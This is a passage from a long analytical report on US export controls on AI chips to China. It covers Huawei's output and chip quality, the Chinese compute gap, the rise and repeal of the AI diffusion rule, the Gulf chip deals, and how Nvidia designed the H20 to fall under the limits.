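Nvidia's finances suggest the loss has been bearable. Its market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, two months before Washington approved the H200 for China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that by May 2026 Huang was saying Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. Customers elsewhere had plenty of money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared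 with about $102 billion for China's largest.

While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips it would have sent to China, so it loses less than the full value of the Chinese market. This could change if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had unsold stock. A smaller chip company with fewer customers would feel the loss sooner.

### Did the controls speed up Huawei?

Chinese chipmakers have gained market share in China. The research firm TrendForce expected them to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21% in a year. The broker Everbright Securities estimated that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier.

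These estimates don't agree well. TrendForce's figures imply that Chinese suppliers had about two-thirds of the market in 2025, while the bank UBS put their share of AI processors at 40% and expected nearly 90% by 2028. *Higher walls, stronger innovation*, from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, puts their share at 41% in 2026, up from about 10% in 2021. The firms may be counting different products, or one may be measuring value and another units. All the figures point to a rising Chinese share, but no single one is reliable enough to use alone.

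One would also expect a ban to raise Huawei's share, because keeping out the leading supplier leaves the others with a larger part of the remaining market. Huawei could double its share without making a better chip, and Chinese companies could still do much of their work on American chips abroad, which don't appear in the domestic figures.

It is unclear how much the controls helped Huawei, because no comparison exists with how it would have done without them. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. FDD (2025) traces that effort to the national semiconductor investment fund Beijing set up in 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*, which argues that the controls backfired, puts the fund's rounds at $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024.

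The second round was about a third larger than the first, and the third was nearly two-thirds larger than the second. The controls may have pushed Beijing to spend more, but so may the worldwide rush into AI chips after 2022, which made governments everywhere more interested in them. The first Trump administration had begun restricting Chinese technology companies by 2019, so only the 2014 round clearly shows what China did without much American pressure.

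Electric vehicles are a rough comparison. Global Times notes that Beijing had written them into its development plans more than two decades ago, and that foreigners noticed only when the industry took off. Chinese carmakers succeeded without an American embargo, which shows that Chinese industrial policy can work without export controls. But advanced chips are far harder to make than cars, so the example doesn't prove that Huawei would have done as well without them.

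Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company wouldn't have developed its recent chip technology if the United States hadn't forced it to. Huawei may have reasons to flatter itself and discourage further controls, but the statement is still evidence for Castro's view. Global Times partly agrees with Xu, writing that the controls "merely pressed the fast-forward button" on work already under way.

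But Xu also said in September 2026 that Huawei wouldn't expand abroad in earnest because it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. If Huawei already has more customers than chips, sending it more customers won't increase its output much this year. The shortage comes from its factories, and American controls on manufacturing equipment helped cause it.

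The controls combine two policies with opposite effects on Huawei. Blocking Nvidia's sales to China gives Huawei customers and profits, while blocking Huawei's access to the machines and foreign factories it needs limits what it can sell to those customers. Castro writes mostly about the first effect. His argument would be strongest if the US banned chip sales but let China buy chipmaking tools freely.

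### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output are uncertain because the company publishes few figures. *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's figure of about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Lutnick's figure has no published method, and his department has a policy to defend. The article also reports that China legally imported about a million chips in 2024 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

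ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* forecasts that Huawei will produce between 300,000 and 600,000 of its flagship Ascend 910C chips in 2026, with much of that production dependent on processors that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made before the controls tightened. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would produce 750,000 of its newest chips that year, equal to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. Anthropic cites a higher projection of 4% of Nvidia's computing performance. The percentages may differ because the Perry World House figure covers only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of several American companies.

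Chips are also hard to count because a 910C contains two processors in one package, so an estimate of processors can look twice as large as an estimate of finished chips. Despite all these problems, output appears to have grown quickly from a very low base.

China's chip production might grow faster. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that China makes small amounts of near-frontier chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that Western rules deny it, using an older type of machine that it can still buy. The paper warns that China could produce such chips at scale if allies leave this gap open. It presents this risk as a reason for tighter controls, but the risk also means that the low estimates for 2026 may not be a good guide to 2030.

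For now, much of what the factories make is unusable. Heffernan cites a September 2026 CNAS estimate that 26% of the chips made with the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, are usable, compared with 90% in Taiwan. Memory is another bottleneck. Changxin Memory Technologies has begun making HBM3, a generation of HBM that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works.

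### How good are Huawei's chips?

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found the Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Heffernan reports that CNAS rates the newer Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and has since released newer chips. In *AI American Dream*, Hudson's David Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates a ratio of about seven for one such pair.

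In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire expected the gap to persist because Nvidia's suppliers keep fitting more transistors into the same area, while Huawei is probably stuck with a manufacturing process several generations old. Huawei therefore has to find other ways to improve each chip, and those are hard to find.

Tom's Hardware has compiled Huawei's published plans. Speeds in the table are in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) on 8-bit numbers.

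| Chip | Planned release | Speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

On these plans, Huawei's 2029 chip would do arithmetic less than half as fast as the chip Nvidia scheduled for late 2026, but its memory would be twice as fast. Fast memory matters most for running models (inference), so Huawei may become a serious supplier of inference chips well before it can match Nvidia's chips for training. That assumes somebody in China can make the memory in large quantities, and Nvidia will have newer chips by 2029.

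Huang responds to comparisons of single chips by arguing that AI work can be split among many processors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China could use four or ten times as many and power them with its cheap electricity. This works technically, up to a point, and Huawei sells systems that link thousands of its chips. But a developer who needs seven Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia needs a supplier that can make seven times as many, and Huawei makes far fewer than that.

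Huang also said that China manufactures 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replies that this kind of figure includes chips for cars and washing machines, which are useless for training a language model.

### Have the controls held Chinese AI back?

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China for *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) that China already has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". The investigation found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the US Entity List. The records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products, but some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or matching specifications, so some military-linked buyers evidently still preferred Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's statement also conflicts with its argument for sales, because a country with more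 than enough chips of its own isn't going to become dependent on American ones.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, counting domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips. The author converted each type into H100s by comparing peak speeds, which ignores memory and software. A colleague worked from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and got nearly the same number. Both were confident only that the true figure lay within a factor of ten.

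Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's founder, have complained of shortages for years. Their complaints grew more specific after November 2026, when BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Listed companies don't gain much by telling investors that their products will be late, although executives can find it convenient to blame Washington for delays.

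Some people in China sound unworried. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, the head of the Chinese lab Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". Castro says much of China's computing power is unused. China could still have a severe shortage if the idle chips are too weak or scattered to train a leading model.

Most estimates put Chinese models about six months behind American ones. The Institute for Progress estimated a gap of six and a half months, with a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training computing power. Its figures, like ChinaTalk's analysis, imply that the gap would be about twice as long without distillation.

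Stanford's AI Index found a much smaller gap. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Critics of the controls like this comparison because the difference is only 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The 39-point difference implies that users would choose the American model in about 56% of direct contests, which is a real but slight preference. Arena measures how much people like the answers, which may not reveal much about a model's ability at difficult research or hacking. In a joint US and British assessment of cyber capabilities, the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest American models.

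Defence24 treats the narrow gap as proof that the controls failed, but this argument also lacks a comparison with what would have happened without them. Chinese labs would have had more computing power and might have caught up or moved ahead. They have also kept using American chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs ran on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those labs could only rent or smuggle. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented machines supplied about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of the part suitable for training leading models.

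So Chinese developers did well partly because restricted chips still reached them. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, still thinks the 2022 ban looks prescient. American companies have since spent billions on data centres, and he regards their privileged access to the best chips as an important reason for their lead. The evidence as a whole supports a modest version of his view, but not Huang's claim that China has all it needs. A shortage of computing power has constrained Chinese labs, though they have made up for much of it by other means.

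### The lead now and the market later

Critics can accept most of this and still oppose the controls. Castro, for example, agrees that the controls delayed Chinese projects and made companies use worse chips, but argues that a delay isn't a success if a stronger competitor emerges from it.

Before 2022, Chinese companies wanted Nvidia chips even though Beijing wanted self-sufficiency. A company that fears losing its supplier has its own reason to accept a worse chip. Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the Chinese AI company iFlytek, said in December 2025 that it had trained its models on domestic chips so that others couldn't hold it hostage, according to Global Times' *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic*. Such customers find faults, write software and show chipmakers what to fix, which a government subsidy can't easily do. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to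 China can backfire* (2025) similarly predicts that depriving China of American-designed chips will make it better at developing its own. This argument holds even though China's ambitions are older than the controls, because it concerns what companies did rather than what Beijing planned.

Renting chips to Chinese companies abroad might have avoided some of the damage. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column opposing the November crackdown, argues that offshore data centres drew Chinese business away from Chinese chip factories and kept the hardware in friendly countries. The columnist also says that the American lead was widening before the crackdown, so the column does not argue that controls achieve nothing.

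*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios for US policy. In the "transactional" scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, it enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. The projected ratio for 2030 depends heavily on how well Chinese chipmaking does.

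| US computing power in 2030 as a multiple of China's | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same rate under either policy, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead. If Castro is right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking succeed, the fair comparison is between strict policy with quick growth and transactional policy with slow growth. Both give a ratio of five, so even on the critics' assumption, strict controls would not reduce the US computing lead by 2030.

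The controls might hurt the US afterwards, since a China with a thriving chip industry would be better placed to keep growing. Before then, the strict policy looks much better for the US, with the ratio doubling from 6 to 12 in 2027. Whether an early lead is worth a stronger rival later depends largely on whether self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage, which Rhodium sees as the central disagreement. Huang expects AI to develop in the normal way, and the Panic columnist would give up a brief advantage for long-term technological leadership.

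Rhodium thinks Washington will probably stay somewhere between the two policies, because the influence of Trump's technology advisers keeps changing and Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Beijing would keep building its own chip industry in the meantime.

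## Why did the AI diffusion rule divide supporters of controls?

Before 2025, US chip controls covered China, other countries under arms embargoes, and places through which chips might reach them. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Supporters of keeping the chips from China disagreed about whether countries such as India and Portugal should need US permission to buy them.

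### Three groups of countries

Officials sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule's text, lists the top tier as the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could buy chips without applying for a licence if it and its parent company were both based in the top tier. It only had to certify once that it wouldn't pass them on or rent them out for certain kinds of AI training.

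The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these countries and for any company with a parent there, wherever the company operated.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, so Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states all came under the same licensing policy. BIS would presume approval of applications until a country reached its limit, then refuse further ones.

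### How many chips the limits allowed

Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

This matches the 50,000 advanced GPUs in the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The limit covered all three years combined, so a country that bought 50,000 H100s in 2025 could not have bought more in 2026. BIS counted computing power instead of chips, so a country buying newer chips with three times the H100's TPP would have reached the limit after about 16,600 of them.

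A developer that ran 50,000 H100s in one cluster at 40% of their peak speed could do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That was the amount of training at which BIS began to control a model's weights. The limit would have left plenty of chips for hospitals, banks and universities, while keeping the next, larger generation of training clusters out of most countries.

A government could double its country's limit by agreeing with Washington to align export controls and technology security. BIS also exempted small orders from the limit, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, and let approved data-centre operators import far more outside it.

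| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's limit, so small orders that needed no license didn't count. Ten unrelated buyers, each ordering the maximum of 1,700 H100s a year without a license, could have brought in 51,000 over three years, slightly more than the country's limit. To prevent abuse, BIS counted subsidiaries of one parent as a single buyer, but a smuggler could still set up several companies with no visible connection.

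One of the two kinds of approved operator was a company from a top-tier country, which could apply once and then build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in India and 70,000 in Poland, within a limit of 250,000 for the whole middle tier.

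A company from a middle-tier country had to apply separately for each country where it wanted to operate, and its allowance rose over time, as shown in the table. BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips belonging to approved operators of either kind didn't count against the host country's limit. By 2027, one approved Indian company could have owned more than six times as many chips in India as all unapproved buyers there combined could get under ordinary licences.

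To be approved, though, operators had to meet the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud security and have an independent assessor check their compliance every year. They also had to cut ties with Chinese military and intelligence bodies, stop depending on advanced Chinese AI chips, and send BIS an inventory of their own chips twice a year.

### The weights of closed models

BIS also put export controls on the weights of AI models for the first time. Once someone has copied a model's weights, limits on the chips needed to train it no longer matter much. The new control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would by default refuse licences to send these weights to any recipient headquartered outside the top tier. Developers who published their weights for anyone to download needed no licence.

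The threshold could rise. If a published model became as capable as one that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, BIS would stop controlling closed models trained with fewer operations. It saw little point in restricting a closed model when anyone could download an equally good one.

Customers in middle-tier countries could use controlled models over the internet, because BIS restricted possession of the weights, not access to the models' output. Top-tier companies could store weights in those countries at sufficiently secure data centres. They needed permission to train a controlled model there, but could adapt an existing one if the extra training used no more than a quarter of the operations in the original run.

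### Why a ban on sales to China doesn't settle what to do about Portugal

A hawk who wants to ban chip sales to China sees no threat in 50,000 chips running in Lisbon unless someone resells them to China. The sensible remedy for that risk is to check buyers and punish resellers. A 50,000-chip cap is a poor tool for this because it blocks honest buyers once the limit is reached but lets through smugglers who buy earlier.

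A different objection concerned India, which has its own border dispute with China and which Washington wants as a partner. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) accepted the rule's basic design but predicted that India would quickly hit its limit because of its size. It also recommended putting Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union, including Poland and Portugal, in the top tier, because they carried little risk of smuggling or misuse and were good markets for American cloud companies. Israel and India had complained about their status.

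The Gulf states are a harder case for a hawk. Their close business links with China are a reason to restrict them, but they also have money, energy and a choice of partners, so a hawk might prefer to sell them chips on condition that they cut those links. BIS already required licences for chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so it could have used those licences to make such bargains without a worldwide rule.

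The limits make more sense to someone who worries about where powerful AI is built, whoever builds it. Officials repeated the December 2024 rule's warnings about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks in the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They wanted vetted operators to run the most capable systems under secure conditions. On this view, a training cluster in a middle-tier country could be a worry even if no chip left the building, because spies might steal the weights or the host government might seize the data centre. Safety-oriented groups had also long wanted large clusters to be supervised, which is easier if they are all in a few friendly countries.

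### The case for the rule, and the case against it

Supporters' most practical argument was that a worldwide licence requirement would leave smugglers with fewer places to go. After BIS extended licensing to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smugglers turned up in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere again, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also treats the rule mainly as a response to chips being rerouted through third countries.

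This is a good argument for licences, inventories and inspections, but a weaker one for country limits, since a limit of 50,000 chips would still allow enough for a smuggling ring. The small-order exemption also left a gap. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to cut it from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then double it annually for three years as chips improved. The case for country limits depended more on keeping the largest clusters in trusted places and on the bargaining power Washington would gain from being able to raise a country's limit.

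Opponents complained first about cost and paperwork. The rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, and the market it regulated was already booming and didn't need government encouragement. Even the Carnegie Endowment thought the 7% limit on approved American companies did little for security, given the other safeguards. Allies also resented being ranked, and Washington needed some of them, including Japan and the Netherlands, which make chip-manufacturing equipment that China wants and had joined the US in restricting it. The rule put both countries in the top tier but left out much of the European Union.

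Opponents of the rule also argued that countries unsure of their supply of Nvidia chips would look for another supplier, and that China's Huawei would be willing to sell to them. This was a reasonable concern in the long term but doubtful in the short term, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for its customers in China. A buyer in Warsaw or Delhi who had reached the rule's limit in 2026 would more likely have waited, or rented from an approved American operator, than switched to Huawei.

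### Who wanted what, January to May 2025

On the day the rule was released, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, argued that the Biden administration had drafted it in secret and would damage American leadership by trying to manage a worldwide market. ITIF warned the same month that countries forced to choose between the US and China might pick whichever would sell to them without interruption. Its criticism was unsurprising, since it also disliked broad chip controls on China.

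Microsoft's objection was narrower. In late February its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the numerical limits for middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft could meet those standards more easily than most competitors, so the change would have benefited it. The position was still coherent, because the standards addressed theft and diversion while the limits mostly restricted sales.

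Seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April and asked him to withdraw the rule, partly because they thought buyers would turn to Chinese substitutes. They were not asking for open trade with China, and one of them, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, introduced a bill that December to stop Commerce from licensing advanced chip sales to China for 30 months. His two positions are consistent if the only purpose of controls is to keep chips from China.

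On 30 April, Anthropic instead supported keeping the rule, with changes. It wanted more money for enforcement, a lower limit for small orders, and a way for middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements with Washington. These changes would have loosened the rule for trustworthy governments and tightened it for unknown buyers.

Other companies welcomed repeal. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that at a hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, preferred "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but added that this didn't mean having no guardrails. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, was happy to see the rule go and wanted simple rules that allies could follow. Oracle, which builds data centres around the world, had urged Washington to "flood the zone" with American technology.

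Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) regretted the decision to repeal the rule but didn't fight to reverse it. In the group's statement that month, *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, MacKenzie quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling the rule "an important step forward". Carson accepted that Donald Trump would design his own controls and asked that they close the routes by which chips reached adversaries. ARI had been campaigning for restrictions on Nvidia's H20, and the administration had just granted them.

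The hawks at FDD saw problems with both the rule and its repeal. Jack Burnham's policy brief for FDD, *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (16 May 2025), called the rule too rigid and said it would have held back AI industries in allied countries. But Burnham also thought that repeal would probably help China exploit gaps in the remaining controls. He proposed letting countries buy freely if they screened foreign investment, matched American export controls and protected their research. This would have kept the rule's conditions but removed its numerical limits.

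FDD and Microsoft therefore wanted similar changes for different reasons, and on enforcement FDD was closer to ARI than to Nvidia. The sharpest disagreement was over the limits themselves. Hardly anyone in this dispute defended China's access to the chips, not even the companies that would later press to sell there.

### The announcement of 13 May

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

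Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. One advised companies on how to spot buyers who might divert chips. Another covered the use of American chips to train AI models. FDD objected that this guidance seemed to let Americans help with Chinese models in ways the Biden administration had restricted.

The third was a warning about Chinese AI chips, including some models of Huawei's Ascend. US rules forbid dealing in goods made or shipped in breach of export controls, and BIS suspected that Huawei had used American technology without permission. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that users of the chips risked fines, loss of export privileges and prison. BIS was making it easier for middle-tier countries to buy Nvidia chips and legally riskier to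 buy Huawei's. That addressed the fear of losing markets to China more directly than repeal alone would have.

### The Gulf chip deals

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and during his visit Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as the first part of a much larger order. Two days later, the US and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American companies would operate much of the campus, which would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building there.

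Even if those chips had been no more powerful than H100s, one year's imports would have been ten times the country limit for 2025 to 2027. But the diffusion rule might have allowed much of the American share, because approved operators' chips didn't count towards that limit. Each American company could have placed up to 7% of its worldwide computing power in the Emirates. G42's share would have been harder to fit within the rule, because an approved Emirati operator could have held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and a Blackwell chip has more than twice the H100's computing power.

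David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the deals as a way to keep the Gulf on American technology instead of leaving it to Huawei. Some China hawks in his own party were uneasy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, warned that agreeing the deals without a new chip rule gave Beijing an opening. FDD raised similar concerns about the region in its May brief, which said Chinese AI firms had gained access to restricted components, data centres and university laboratories through investments in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

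A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that the Gulf states should stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors in return for access to US chips. It had also warned that the government didn't have enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals, noting that one agreement between Microsoft and G42 had taken months. The Gulf licences did come slowly. In November 2025, six months after the announcements, Commerce authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, which was substantial but far fewer than the figures reported in May.

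### Eighteen months without a replacement

The administration worked first on promoting exports. In July 2025 Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an order to encourage other countries to adopt American AI technology. Commerce opened the resulting programme on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It would select and promote packages that combined chips with other layers of AI technology. Neither the order nor the programme decided which buyers needed a licence.

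A replacement rule reached the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulation. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, which relies on Reuters, describes a draft that would have required foreign companies to invest in return for chips. An official told Reuters that the draft never got beyond an early stage. Linking chips to investment would have made export controls a bargaining tool for general economic purposes, which is quite different from why the hawks and the safety groups wanted them.

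Meanwhile the diffusion rule was still on the books. BIS had announced in May 2025 only that it would rescind the rule, though headlines reported that it already had. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for a decision on the announcement. Commerce told GAO that it had "initiated" a rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed, so there was no final repeal for Congress to review. But Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that GAO treated the order not to enforce the rule as a new rule, which BIS was legally required to send to Congress but had not.

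BIS even edited the diffusion rule's text while ignoring it. When the agency opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) rewrote a paragraph that the rule had added to the code a year earlier.

This left exporters unsure which licence requirements applied. The diffusion rule had replaced the older list of places that needed licences with a worldwide requirement, and if nobody enforced that requirement, the older one might have come back. The uncertainty extended to sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these sales needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was, and that Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap. The officials may have been right about the law, but BIS evidently thought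 exporters needed clarification.

### The rule of November 2026

After leaving the diffusion rule unenforced for 18 months, BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exemption, the scheme for approved data-centre operators and the control on model weights. It also removed the country limits.

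The new rule went back to naming countries. About 40 already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, and gave itself a way to add more. There is an exception in those five countries for companies with American headquarters, but they must still let the exporter report the sale to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The UAE has separate arrangements that favour a list of approved companies. BIS also required licences for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

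Portugal and Poland benefited because they no longer faced a limit. Malaysia and Singapore were worse off because their local companies now needed licences even for small orders that the diffusion rule would have exempted. A hawk who opposed the diffusion rule would want roughly this outcome, with restrictions where chips leak to China and few elsewhere. But adding Brazil gave some support to the Carnegie Endowment's prediction that the problem would spread to Latin America and force Washington to keep extending its list.

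Safety-oriented groups lost more, because the November rule doesn't replace the control on model weights and sets no general limit on how much computing power a company can gather outside the closest allies. An American company can build a very large training cluster in a country that isn't on the list, and BIS will look into it mainly if Chinese customers use it.

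## How did each camp respond to the ban on Nvidia's H20 and its reversal?

In April 2025, a month before dropping the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the ban in July, during trade talks with Beijing, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. China hawks and safety-oriented groups had both wanted the ban. When it ended, they and some market-oriented analysts protested in a joint letter that didn't mention the dangers of AI itself.

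### How Nvidia got the H20 under the limits

Nvidia based the H20 on the H100. It cut the arithmetic speed by 85% but gave the new chip more and faster memory than the original H100.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |

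The H20's memory and density figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with the H20's density of 2.9 needed a licence if its TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20's TPP was 1.3% below that limit. At a density of 3.2, the limit would have been 1,600, well below the H20's TPP. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*.

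Nvidia made the H20 comply with the export rules partly by switching off cores. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 78 active groups of cores, compared with 132 in the fastest H100s. Switching off cores lowers a chip's TPP without shrinking its silicon, so its performance density also falls. Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix arithmetic in the remaining cores, because the chip's speed fell much further than its number of cores. BIS no longer restricted connection speed, so Nvidia could let H20s exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the H800.

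### Good at answering, bad at training

A model with 70 gigabytes of weights to reread for each word-fragment, or token, can answer a single user no faster than this:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

This assumes that the chip handles one request at a time and reads nothing else from memory. On those assumptions, the H20 is 19% faster, close to the "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues announced in November 2023, before mass production began. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* repeated their figure in April 2025, and it became a central claim in the campaign against the chip.

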